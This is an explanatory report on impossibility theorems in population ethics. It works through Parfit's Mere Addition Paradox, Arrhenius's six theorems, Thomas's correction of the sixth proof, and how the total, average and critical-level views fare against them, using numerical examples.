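# Impossibility theorems in population ethics: what they settled, and whether AI would add more of the same

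## What is population ethics, and what is an impossibility theorem?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Such choices are common. A couple decides whether to have another child, a health service weighs treatment for the young (who may go on to have children) against treatment for the old, and a government's climate policy changes how many people the Earth can support. The possible outcomes differ in how many people ever live and how well their lives go, so comparing them requires a view about both.

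A population axiology ranks possible populations, including populations of different sizes, as better, worse or equally good. Greaves's 2017 survey article *Population axiology* explains that a population includes everyone who ever lives, from the remote past to the remote future. The ranking concerns how good an outcome is and leaves open what anyone ought to do about it, so someone could think the larger of two populations is better and still deny that anybody has a duty to have children. The subject also matters to people who aren't utilitarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) points out that the problem arises for anyone who thinks, as most people do, that there is some reason to make the world better when no promise or right stands in the way.

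Such a ranking is based on welfare levels. A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, fixes the zero point by comparison with a life that has no good or bad components. A life exactly as good for the person as that one has neutral welfare, a better one has positive welfare and is worth living, and a worse one has negative welfare. Hedonists take the components to be pleasure and pain. Other theories of welfare use different components, but the arguments below don't much depend on which theory is right. They do need numbers that allow us to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Philosophers also stipulate that everything besides welfare (desert, justice, shared culture) is equal between the populations, so that the comparison depends only on welfare levels.

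Three views recur throughout this report. In stating them, n is the number of people who ever live, w₁ to wₙ are their welfare levels, and V is the value of the population.

- The total view: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- The average view: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n
- The critical-level view: V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed positive number

On the critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level, c. A life with welfare between zero and c is worth living for the person who has it, but adding it makes the outcome worse.

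These three views always agree when two populations are the same size, because dividing both totals by the same n, or subtracting the same n × c from both, cannot change which is larger. So a person can have settled opinions about every fixed-size comparison and, as Greaves notes, still have no answer when the sizes differ. Suppose one population has 10 people at level 100 and another has 25 people at level 50. The totals are 1,000 and 1,250, so the total view favours the larger population. The averages are 100 and 50, so the average view favours the smaller one. With c at 40, the critical-level values are 600 and 250, so the critical-level view also favours the smaller one.

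The position of the zero point also matters when populations differ in size. If philosophers decided that they had set it 40 units too low, they would have to subtract 40 from every life. That wouldn't affect a comparison between two populations of ten, because both totals would fall by 400. Here the populations are ten and 25, so one total falls by 400 and the other by 1,000, which reverses the total view's verdict. The arithmetic is the same as for a critical level of 40.

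A further difficulty is that it is unclear whom adding a person could benefit. In a fixed population, a better outcome is usually better for somebody, but an extra person has a welfare level in one outcome and none in the other. Nor can adding a person be neutral, if neutral means that the worlds with and without the extra person are equally good. Greaves relays a short argument for this by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 5 leaves the world exactly as good as the original, and that adding the same person at level 100 does too. Then the two resulting worlds must be equally good, but they aren't, since the same person is far better off in the second.

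### The Mere Addition Paradox

Modern population ethics dates from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Among the views it criticizes is the total view, which counts only the sum of welfare. On this view, enough tiny amounts of welfare outweigh any large amount, just as, in Parfit's comparison, the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles holding one drop each. The total view therefore implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The 1984 wording, reproduced in Ryberg (2019), *Repugnant Conclusion*, specifies at least ten billion excellent lives.

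Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004) reprints a 1986 essay that summarises the book's argument. It asks the reader to picture the larger population living painless but drab lives, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". Because the world's resources are limited, no one will ever face this choice, but Parfit argues that a principle for ranking outcomes must rank imagined ones too. He adds that this outcome is not hard to imagine, since we can picture one drab life and then suppose that there are very many of them.

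Parfit's more troubling claim was that dropping the total view, the obvious reaction, doesn't help enough, because people hold other beliefs, independent of that view, that lead towards the same conclusion. *Future Generations* (Parfit 1982) had already raised the problem of "mere addition", and his later book made it famous. The problem needs only three populations, and the figures here are illustrative.

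| Population | People and welfare levels | Total | Average | Critical-level value with c = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 | 100 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 | 200 |

The ten original people are exactly as well off in A+ as in A, but A+ also contains ten others, whose lives are well worth living. To rule out injustice, Parfit sets the case before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. One group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, the other lives in the Americas, and neither knows that the other exists. He asks whether A+ is worse than A, not whether it is better, since plenty of people think extra lives add nothing. Average well-being is lower in A+, at 75 instead of 100, and there is inequality. But if A+ is worse, it would have been better if the second group had never lived, although they are glad to be alive and harm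 no one. Parfit thinks most people cannot honestly believe that.

Parfit replies to anyone who declines to compare A and A+ at all that if the second group in A+ were innocent people under constant torture, everyone would agree that this population was worse than A. So it must make sense, at least sometimes, to compare a population with the same population plus extra people.

Now move from A+ to B. Both contain twenty people, and they can be the same twenty, so this is a familiar kind of comparison. Ten people fall from 100 to 80 and ten rise from 50 to 80. The losers lose 20 each and the gainers gain 30 each. The total goes up by 100, the average goes up from 75 to 80, and the inequality disappears. Someone who cares about the sum of benefits should prefer B, and so should someone who cares about equality. To resist, one would have to think that the smaller loss to the best-off people matters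 more than the greater gain to the worst-off, a position Parfit calls Elitist and expects most readers to reject. (He actually inserts a stage called Divided B, in which both groups have reached the common level but the ocean still separates them. Crossing the ocean then makes no difference to how good the outcome is.)

So B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A. It follows that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+. Yet many people who compare A and B directly judge B worse, because although it has twice as many people, every one of them is worse off than anyone in A. This belief and the first two cannot all be true.

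One complaint is that the argument misleadingly presents the newcomers as harmless, when the move to B makes the original ten worse off for the newcomers' benefit. Parfit restates the case in reply. He supposes that A+ is how the world actually was in some past century, with both groups there from the beginning, so that nobody is added, and with no change to follow. One can still ask whether it would have been better had the worse-off group never existed, and whether a shift to B would have been an improvement. The answers seem to be the same as before.

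Each of the three views escapes the contradiction by giving up one of the beliefs. The total view ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, so it denies that B is worse than A. The average view ranks A first, B second and A+ last, so it denies that the extra people are harmless. A critical-level view with c at 70 gives the same order as the average view, but because lives at level 50 fall below the threshold. If c is 55 instead, A has a value of 450, A+ 400 and B 500, which puts B first and A+ last. The ranking therefore depends on a number that critical-level theorists have to defend.

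The drop from 100 to 80 may not trouble anyone much, but we can repeat the argument from B. We add 20 people at level 40 and then bring everybody to 64, using the same two steps in the same proportions. Each round doubles the population and multiplies the common welfare level by 0.8, so after k rounds there are 10 × 2ᵏ people at level 100 × 0.8ᵏ.

| Rounds | People | Welfare level of each | Total |
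|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.7 | about 110,000 |
| 21 | 20,971,520 | 0.92 | about 19.3 million |

If 100 stands for an excellent life and anything under 1 for a life barely worth living, 21 rounds are enough to get from one to the other. Starting from ten billion people instead of ten, the final population would be about 21 quadrillion. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, reached here without assuming the total view.

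This chain has a gap, because "not worse than" may not pass along a chain the way "better than" does. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, illustrates this with careers. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writer's career is worse than the second's. If populations are like careers, 21 steps of "not worse" don't show how the first and last populations compare. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit, is to assume that any two populations are comparable, so that "not worse" means "at least as good".

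The other repair makes every step a definite improvement. Suppose the arrival of the ten newcomers at 50 also lifts the original ten from 100 to 101. Everyone who already existed is then slightly better off, and the extra lives are worth living. Levelling everyone at 80 takes 21 from each member of the top group and gives 30 to each member of the bottom group. In Parfit's more elaborate version, the Second Paradox, the original population rises to 105 while so many groups at 45 come into existence that the best-off are a fraction of one per cent of everyone. Almost everyone is now equally well off, which is meant to answer people who object to inequality. The best-off group then gives up a little so that an equally large group can gain much more. Repeating this group after group and round after round leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

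Parfit thinks this argument differs from the one that "proves" a heap of sand is still a heap after every grain has been removed. The heap argument relies on steps that supposedly make no difference, whereas each step here is supposed to make things better. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify a step that is not an improvement.

### What a theorem adds

Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a theory without such consequences, and called this undiscovered theory "Theory X". An impossibility theorem shows that no theory of a given description exists. It proves that no population axiology can meet every condition on a list of adequacy conditions, which are requirements that a satisfactory axiology is supposed to meet, so anyone who accepts all but one of the conditions must reject the last.

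The paradox turns into a small theorem of this kind once the conditions are general. Suppose that any two populations are comparable, and that if one is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Now add three conditions:

1. Adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, never makes a population worse.
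2. Of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality and a higher total is better than an unequal one with a lower total.
3. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

Arrhenius credits an informal version of the result to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who presented it in 1989. The chain above is a proof of the result. Each round applies the first condition to add people and the second to equalize everyone's welfare, and enough rounds contradict the third. Arrhenius's own theorems use weaker conditions, which makes them harder to avoid, but their proofs are more complex.

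Any two of the three conditions can hold together, so the conflict requires all three. The total view meets the first two. The average view meets the last two, as does a critical-level view whose threshold lies above lives barely worth living. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a ranking in 1991 that meets the first and third. It gives full weight to the best-off person's positive welfare and steadily less to each next person's, so the value of any number of drab lives stays under a ceiling. But it also implies that taking welfare from the better-off to give the same amount to the worse-off makes things worse. Greaves reports that Sider offered the ranking only as a counterexample, not as a view he thought true.

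In what follows, an option is a combination of conditions that someone might hope to hold together, and a theorem removes an option by showing that the combination is inconsistent. This theorem removes the option of holding all three conditions, given comparability and the chaining assumption. It also removes every longer list that includes those three, since adding conditions cannot make an inconsistent set consistent. It does not rule out any pair of the conditions, and it refutes none of the views in the table, since each already violates a condition. The background assumptions are also part of the option, so someone who denies that all populations are comparable can keep the three conditions as far as this proof goes.

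The theorem shows that the conditions are inconsistent, but not which one to give up. Parfit makes this point about the paradox: one cannot reject the claim that A+ is no worse than A just because it conflicts with the other two beliefs, since "this could be said against each belief". The reason for rejecting one condition rather than another has to come from outside the theorem. Arrhenius likewise takes the inconsistency as a reason to give up at least one of the conditions, then examines them one by one. Thornley, presenting later theorems in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, calls the right response to them "another question" and answers it with a personal judgement that isn't part of the proofs.

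Philosophers have long worked on that other question. Greaves and Ord describe much of the field's history since 1984 as a series of attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit was still looking for a way to avoid it in 2016. People who know the proofs disagree about whether the search has failed. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, argue that Parfit left all the parts of a satisfactory theory and that someone only had to assemble them, and Knutsson thinks that largely correct answers have been in print for decades. Decades of skilled work have made the conflict precise but have not resolved it. If AI systems could do many times as much of this work, should we expect them to resolve the conflict or to keep making it more precise?

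## How do the impossibility proofs work?

Philosophers have made the conflict more precise mainly by weakening the conditions that the proofs use as premises. One condition is weaker than another if every theory that meets the second also meets the first, but not the reverse. A theorem that uses weaker conditions is stronger, because anyone who wants to avoid the conflict has to reject a more modest claim.

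At first, the assumptions grew stronger. Parfit had asked readers to judge a few particular populations. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, derived the Repugnant Conclusion from two general principles, the Mere Addition Principle (extra lives worth living do no harm) and Non-Antiegalitarianism (equality with a higher total is better). Arrhenius, in his 2000 doctoral dissertation, calls Ng's assumptions stronger than Parfit's, since a principle about every population assumes more than a judgment about one. In 1991, the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published a formal proof from slightly stronger assumptions still.

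These two papers added generality. Parfit's readers could hope that a cleverer theory would deal with his cases, but Ng could conclude that Theory X does not exist. This didn't trouble him much, since he found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling. He recommended the total view for impartial comparisons, while allowing people to favour themselves where their own interests are at stake.

Arrhenius began weakening the premises because the earlier proofs left two ways to avoid the impossibility that were fairly easy to accept. One was to drop the Mere Addition Principle. Ng suggested this to anyone who could not accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius reports that Parfit also had doubts about the principle. Parfit wrote to him that if the extra people have lives only just worth living, most people find it easy to believe that their existence makes the outcome worse.

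The other way out of the paradox was to question whether welfare can be measured precisely enough. Non-Antiegalitarianism compares totals, so it makes sense only if we can measure gains and losses of welfare on a common scale. The philosopher James Griffin doubted that we can do this for lives as different as an excellent one and a drab one. We may know that the excellent life is better without knowing how many times better, or even thinking that the question has an answer. If he is right, the principle does not apply to the populations in the paradox, and the contradiction disappears. Arrhenius accepted this as a legitimate escape from the proofs that existed at the time.

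### The second theorem

Arrhenius's second theorem is a version of the Mere Addition Paradox that leaves less room for either way out. His own proofs are long and use a lot of set notation. Thomas's 2016 note, *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, fits all six proofs into twelve pages, in notation that is easy to learn.

n⟨x⟩ is a population of n people who all have welfare level x, and a plus sign joins groups. P ≾ Q means that Q is at least as good as P, and P ≺ Q means that Q is better. Welfare levels are whole numbers. A life at level A is excellent, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. The relation ≾ is transitive, so if P ≾ Q and Q ≾ R, then P ≾ R. The theorem has three conditions.

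- Egalitarian Dominance: for any levels x < y and any n, n⟨x⟩ ≺ n⟨y⟩. Of two equal populations of the same size, the one in which everybody is better off is better.
- Dominance Addition: for any levels x > y and z > 0, and any m and n, m⟨y⟩ ≾ m⟨x⟩ + n⟨z⟩. If everyone's life improves and some extra people come to have lives worth living, the outcome is at least as good as before.
- Inequality Aversion: for any levels x > y > z and any m, there is a number C such that m⟨x⟩ + C⟨z⟩ ≾ (m + C)⟨y⟩. However many people are at the top, some number of people at the bottom is large enough that putting everyone at the level in between is at least as good.

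The proof starts with any number m of excellent lives at level A. Applying Inequality Aversion to the levels A + 1, 2 and 1 gives a number C. The proof then has three steps, illustrated here with m = 10, A = 100 and C = 990.

| Step | Example | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| m⟨A⟩ ≾ m⟨A+1⟩ + C⟨1⟩ | 10 lives at 100 are no better than 10 at 101 plus 990 at 1 | Dominance Addition |
| m⟨A+1⟩ + C⟨1⟩ ≾ (m + C)⟨2⟩ | these are no better than 1,000 at 2 | Inequality Aversion |
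| (m + C)⟨2⟩ ≺ (m + C)⟨3⟩ | these are worse than 1,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

By transitivity, m⟨A⟩ ≺ (m + C)⟨3⟩. Since m can be any number, every population of excellent lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, so no axiology can meet the three conditions and avoid it.

The number 990 comes from the total view. In the second step the top ten lose 99 each, 990 in all, and everyone else gains 1. With 990 gainers the losses and gains cancel, and both populations have a total of 2,000. A theory that gives less weight to the worst-off will require a larger number. The dissertation mentions a rule that favors equality once the worst-off make up 99.99% of the population, which requires 99,990 people at level 1. A theory that counted every unit lost at the top a thousand times would require 990,000. The proof works for any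 finite number because Dominance Addition allows any number of newcomers, so we can find out how many the theory requires and add that many.

Some theories, such as Sider's ranking, fail Inequality Aversion because no number of people at a low level can outweigh a few at a high level. If each successive person in that ranking counts for a tenth less than the one before, ten people at level 101 are worth about 658, while no population at level 2, however large, is worth more than 20. The average view instead fails at the first step, because adding the newcomers lowers the average from 100 to 2.

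This version improves on Ng's because each condition is weaker. Someone can reject Mere Addition by saying that extra drab lives make a good world worse, but to reject Dominance Addition they have to say this even when everybody who would have existed anyway is better off. Inequality Aversion uses no totals or averages and requires only that we can tell which of two lives is better, so Griffin's doubts about measurement don't apply to it. A theory can also satisfy it while giving far more weight to the best-off than to anybody else.

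Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition in a weaker form, on which the outcome with the newcomers is merely "not worse". The argument then shows only that 10 lives at 100 are not at least as good as 1,000 at 3, so someone could hold that neither population is better and that they aren't equally good either. But this still contradicts Arrhenius's condition against the Repugnant Conclusion, which requires some population of excellent lives to be at least as good as every population of drab ones.

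### Small steps and a finite ladder

Most readers who want to resist the proof will probably do so at the second step, where ten people fall from 101 to 2 so that 990 others can rise from 1 to 2. Arrhenius illustrates the worry with a case where lives at levels 1 and 2 differ only in that people at level 1 feel a mildly painful pinprick in the thumb on their fifth birthday. It's reasonable to think that no number of avoided pinpricks could make up for the ruin of ten superb lives.

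Arrhenius replies that a gain can be significant and still leave a life barely worth living. He imagines a child with an incurable disease who will die before the age of ten, and a medicine that would add a couple of years. Even with the medicine, the child's lifetime welfare remains very low. Yet giving a couple of extra years to each of a vast number of such children does seem able to outweigh losses to a few of the best-off people.

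A better reply, I think most readers would agree, is one that avoids comparing great losses with tiny gains at all.

Arrhenius can derive Inequality Aversion from a condition he calls Non-Elitism, which concerns a much smaller trade. One person near the top loses a little welfare, and some number of worse-off people rise to that person's new level. Each of them can gain as much as the one person loses, or more. Non-Elitism requires only that some number of gainers makes the trade at least as good as leaving things alone.

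Suppose that one gainer for each loser is enough, and that we start with one person at 5 and seven at 1. First, the person at 5 drops to 4 and one of the others rises from 1 to 4. Next, these two drop to 3 and two more rise from 1 to 3. Finally, these four drop to 2 and the remaining four rise from 1 to 2. No trade made things worse, so eight people at 2 are at least as good as one at 5 and seven at 1, which is what Inequality Aversion requires for these levels. The same procedure leads from 101 down to 2 in 99 rounds. The group doubles in every round, so starting with ten people at 101 takes about 6 × 10³⁰ people in all, compared with 1,000 by direct addition. That number is absurdly large, but it is finite. Anyone who still objects to lowering those ten people to 2 has to say which round made things worse.

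This argument depends on finite fine-grainedness, the assumption that a finite number of slight decreases leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thomas pictures neighbouring welfare levels as differing by about as much as one gram of chocolate adds to a life. He notes a slight tension between making the steps that small and having finitely many of them span the whole range.

The proofs need the assumption's finiteness to be valid, because transitivity carries a comparison across any finite number of steps but not across an endless series. The assumption's fineness makes the premises believable. In its exact form, Non-Elitism applies to any two neighbouring levels, however far apart they are, so the contradiction would follow even if one gap were enormous. But anyone who found such a gap would have a good reason to reject Non-Elitism there.

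Arrhenius's first theorem is essentially a ladder of this kind. Its main premise, the Quantity Condition, holds that a large enough increase in population can make up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare. Ninety-eight such steps take welfare from 100 down to 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, an equally large population with everyone at 3 is better than the one at 2, which again yields the Repugnant Conclusion.

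Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, argues that the proofs work even if welfare is continuous, so that no two levels are neighbours. He doubts that welfare comes in infinitely fine shades, but if there is always another level in between, we can select a series of levels spaced as finely as we like and run the proof on those alone. A theory that contradicts itself about populations at these levels is inconsistent, whatever it implies about the rest. This argument doesn't establish that a finite series of small steps reaches all the way down, and lexical views can avoid the proof by denying that it does.

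### Doing without harmless additions

The other condition one could reject is Dominance Addition. Someone who thinks that adding 990 drab lives to a world of ten excellent ones makes it much worse may still think so even if the ten gain one unit each. The third theorem therefore replaces the assumption that adding good lives is harmless with Non-Sadism, the condition that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding any number of people with lives worse than neutral.

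Critical-level views fail this condition. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999), which contains an early form of the third theorem, gives an example with a critical level of 10. Adding ten people at level 5 then counts as −50, while adding one person at −10 counts as −20. On such a view, adding one bad life is therefore better than adding ten good ones, which is a case of the Sadistic Conclusion.

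The third theorem also needs a condition about suffering, Non-Extreme Priority, which says that raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones matters at least as much as sparing one person a life slightly worse than neutral. Together with Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion, this condition implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which an unaffected group of people exists either way. For some such group, adding enough lives barely worth living is always better than adding excellent ones. The theorem has to assume that this is false, which is a slightly stronger assumption than rejecting the plain Repugnant Conclusion, but its premise about additions is weaker.

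Arrhenius lists theories that each break only one of the five conditions, to show that none is redundant. The total view breaks only the condition against repugnant additions, and a critical-level view breaks only Non-Sadism. Maximax, which ranks populations by their best-off member, breaks Inequality Aversion. Maximin, which ranks them by their worst-off member, breaks Non-Extreme Priority. He has to invent a theory that breaks only Egalitarian Dominance, and on that theory all populations are equally good.

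Non-Sadism is still a demanding condition. It rules out any theory on which adding one life very slightly below neutral can be better than adding billions of lives very slightly above it, and some theorists think that ranking is defensible. For the fourth theorem, Arrhenius weakens this to Weak Non-Sadism, which requires only that there be some number of lives, at some negative level, that is never better to add than lives worth living. The number can be a trillion, and the lives can be arbitrarily bad. In return, he replaces Inequality Aversion and Non-Extreme Priority with Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, which are logically stronger but, in his view, at least as convincing. General Non-Extreme Priority extends the claim about slight suffering to a slight change at any level of welfare.

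### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

A simple answer to all four theorems is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Ng, J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and several other philosophers did. Arrhenius then made this answer insufficient by weakening the one premise that all the earlier proofs shared.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds terrible lives to the larger population. For any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population that consists of those terrible lives and enough others barely worth living. The total view implies this because it ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, while ten at −100 and 2,001 at 1 have a total of 1,001.

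Any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but not vice versa. A proof that assumes only that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false therefore assumes less than the older proofs. It also applies to some people the older proofs did not. As Arrhenius points out, someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant one because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

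The fifth theorem, from 2003, shows the difficulty this person faces. Its premises are Egalitarian Dominance, Dominance Addition, General Non-Extreme Priority and General Non-Elitism, a form of Non-Elitism that allows any background population. In the following example, each population is at least as good as the one above it. As before, the numbers come from the total view, and another theory may need larger ones.

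| Population | Total | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 100 | 1,000 | |
| 10 at 101 | 1,010 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 10 at 102, 1,010 at 1 | 2,030 | Dominance Addition |
| 20 at 102, 990 at 1, 10 at −100 | 2,030 | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 1,010 at 3, 10 at −100 | 2,030 | General Non-Elitism, repeated |

The terrible lives first appear in the fourth row, where ten people fall one level at a time from 1 to −100 while ten others rise from 1 to 102. In the last row, the twenty people at the top come down to 3 and the 990 at the bottom come up to 3, but the ten at −100 stay there.

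Giving suffering any finite extra weight does not block this. If each unit of negative welfare counts a hundred times, the ten terrible lives count as −100,000, and adding about 34,000 people at level 3 makes up for them and gives a higher total than the ten excellent lives. To stop the argument at the fourth row, someone must accept that sparing one person a slight worsening can matter more than lifting any number of people from drab lives to excellent ones.

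### The sixth theorem

The fifth theorem relies on Dominance Addition, which critics of Mere Addition already doubted. The sixth, which Arrhenius published in 2009 and revised in 2011, combines the fourth theorem's premises with a condition aimed at the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He considers its conditions weaker and more compelling than those of any other theorem in the literature.

- Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
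- General Non-Extreme Priority: there is some number of people such that raising them all from barely worth living to excellent is at least as good as sparing one person a slight loss, whatever that person's level and whoever else exists.
- Non-Elitism: for a slight loss to one better-off person, there is some number of worse-off people whose rise to that person's new level makes up for it.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives, at some negative level, such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those.
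- Weak Quality Addition: for any background population, there is some population of excellent lives, and some number of terrible lives, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Apart from universal indifference, the views that violate Egalitarian Dominance usually ignore some people's welfare. Arrhenius's dissertation discusses views on which only the welfare of people alive today matters. Such a view ranks two populations three centuries from now as equally good, even if everyone in one is far better off.

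General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism are hard to deny because the sacrifice is so small. To deny the first is to think that one person's gram of chocolate can matter more than excellent lives for any number of others. To deny Non-Elitism is to protect a well-off person's gram of chocolate against any number of people who have less and would gain at least as much. Both conditions let a theory set the number of beneficiaries as high as it likes. (Later theorems about risk shrink the sacrifice further, to a small chance of a loss.)

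Well-known theories violate Weak Non-Sadism, though it looks almost trivial. On a critical-level view with the level set at 10, adding any number of lives at −100 is less bad than adding 23 times as many lives at 5. The average view also violates the condition. If a million people are at 100, adding a thousand people in agony at −100 lowers the average to about 99.8, while adding a million people at 1 lowers it to 50.5, so on this view adding the people in agony is better.

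Weak Quality Addition is the condition that the total view violates. Denying it means accepting that, in some world, adding people who suffer horribly can be better than adding any number of people with excellent lives, provided that enough people with drab lives are added too.

The proof has two stages. The first, which is the proof of the fourth theorem, shows that adding drab lives can be better than adding excellent ones. It starts with ten excellent lives and a background population of five people at level 3.

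| Population | Total | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 100, 5 at 3 | 1,015 | |
| 13 at 100, 2 at −100 | 1,100 | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 13 at 100, 13 at 2, 1,274 at 1 | 2,600 | Weak Non-Sadism, used twice |
| 1,300 at 2 | 2,600 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 1,300 at 3 | 3,900 | Egalitarian Dominance |

The proof has to go through terrible lives because no condition on the list allows us simply to add good lives to a population. It first gives two of the background people terrible lives, compensating with three more excellent lives. It then replaces the two people with terrible lives with a crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living, which Weak Non-Sadism permits however large the crowd is. Five people at level 3 appear in both the first population and the last. With those five as the background, adding 1,295 people at level 3 is better than adding ten people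 at level 100.

The second stage brings terrible lives into the winning population. By the same reasoning, 1,800 people at 3 are a better addition to that background than 15 people at 100. General Non-Extreme Priority allows us to lower four of the 1,800 to −100 and raise five others to 100 in compensation. Both sides of the comparison now include five people at 100, so we can count those five as part of the background. Adding four terrible lives and 1,791 drab ones to this larger background is therefore better than adding ten excellent lives.

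Arrhenius thinks that neither better measurement of welfare nor giving up transitivity would solve the problem. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that we cannot combine individual preferences into a social ranking in a way that meets certain reasonable conditions, and the usual remedy is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius's theorem already allows all such comparisons, and the contradiction remains. Every step also relies on transitivity, which some philosophers reject. Arrhenius answers that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that the result is then a situation in which every available action is wrong.

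### The mistake in the sixth proof

Thomas found that the sixth theorem's proof does not quite prove what Arrhenius stated. Arrhenius meant to show that his first four conditions lead to a single background population against which the terrible and drab lives win, however many terrible lives there are and however bad they are. But in the example, the background includes five excellent lives because it takes five to compensate for four people sinking to −100, and it would take 425 to compensate for 400 people sinking that far. The background therefore depends on which terrible lives are chosen. This makes no difference on the total view, where whatever both sides share cancels out, but it may on other theories.

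In the 2011 version, the slip appears to be in the third lemma. Arrhenius applies Weak Quality Addition to a background population to obtain a number of terrible lives. He then adds enough excellent lives to the background to compensate for them and applies Weak Quality Addition again, assuming that the number of terrible lives stays the same. But the condition may require a different number of terrible lives for the enlarged background. Compensating for those would take a different number of excellent lives, which would change the background again, and so on.

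Thomas proves that the four conditions do imply a slightly weaker conclusion. For any number of terrible lives at any negative level, there is some background population to which adding those lives and enough drab ones is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. He thinks this is not much less repugnant than the original, though he admits that the difference is hard to understand.

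Suppose someone thinks that in any given world there is a number of terrible lives that no quantity of drab ones could redeem, but that this number rises without limit from one world to another. Thomas's proof doesn't rule out combining this view with all five of Arrhenius's conditions. To rule it out, we have to strengthen Weak Quality Addition so that one number of terrible lives, at one level, is enough in every world. The view is unattractive, since it is hard to see why the presence of other people, whom the choice doesn't affect, should make a greater amount of horrible suffering redeemable.

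The first five theorems still hold in Thomas's reconstruction, so the correction matters most to people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject Dominance Addition. The fourth theorem leads only to a conclusion they already accept, and the fifth uses a premise they deny. Only the sixth challenges their view, and it now relies on a somewhat stronger condition than the one Arrhenius proposed.

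## Which views are left, and what does each give up?

Any consistent theory must reject at least one premise of each of Arrhenius's proofs. The remaining views differ in which premises they reject and in how hard those premises are to give up.

### Totals, averages and critical levels

The total view breaks only one condition in each of the six theorems, the one that excludes some form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Its defenders reason that good lives are good, so more of them must be better. But the view also has other unwelcome implications. Suppose ten people are at −100. Lifting them all to neutral adds 1,000 to the total, while leaving them there and creating 1,001 people at level 1 adds 1,001, so the total view ranks creating the new people higher. Knutsson (2024) points to a case Magnus Vinding described in 2021, in which someone adds a small number of hellish lives in order to bring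 a vast population from near-maximal bliss to maximal bliss. Ten lives at −100 subtract 1,000 from the total, but raising 1,001 people from 99 to 100 adds 1,001.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a world of drab lives has a low average however many people it contains. But it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add some lives of suffering than to add a larger number of lives worth living. If 100 people are at level 100, adding ten people at −10 lowers the average to 90 (9,900 / 110), while adding 1,000 people at 10 lowers it to about 18 (20,000 / 1,100). On the average view, it is therefore better to add the ten people whose lives are worse than nothing. This violates both Non-Sadism and its weaker version.

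If the original hundred people had never existed, the averages would be −10 and 10, and the average view would give the right answer. So what the view implies about the newcomers depends on people the choice doesn't affect. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, thinks this looks fatal to the view. He argues that we shouldn't have to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were, or aliens on the far side of the universe, to compare two possible additions to the world. Philosophers call this requirement separability. It is not among Arrhenius's conditions, and some egalitarians reject it because they think inequality across the whole population matters.

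Ng's Theory X′ is a compromise between total and average welfare. In one version, a population of n people with average welfare a has the value (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × a. When n is small, each added person raises the factor in brackets by nearly 0.01, so the value is roughly proportional to total welfare. When n is in the thousands, the factor is close to 1, so the value is close to the average. In the example above, the hundred people have a value of about 63. Adding the ten bad lives lowers it to 60, and adding the thousand good ones lowers it to 18, so Theory X′ also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

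Theory X′ also breaks the Quantity Condition, but Thomas doubts that this counts against it. The theory allows a larger population to make up for a small enough drop in welfare. If 100 people are at level 100, some larger population at level 64 is better. If 1,000 people are at level 100, the drop has to be less than about 0.004. The Quantity Condition requires the same standard for a "slight" drop at every population size, and Thomas isn't sure that anyone has an intuition that strong.

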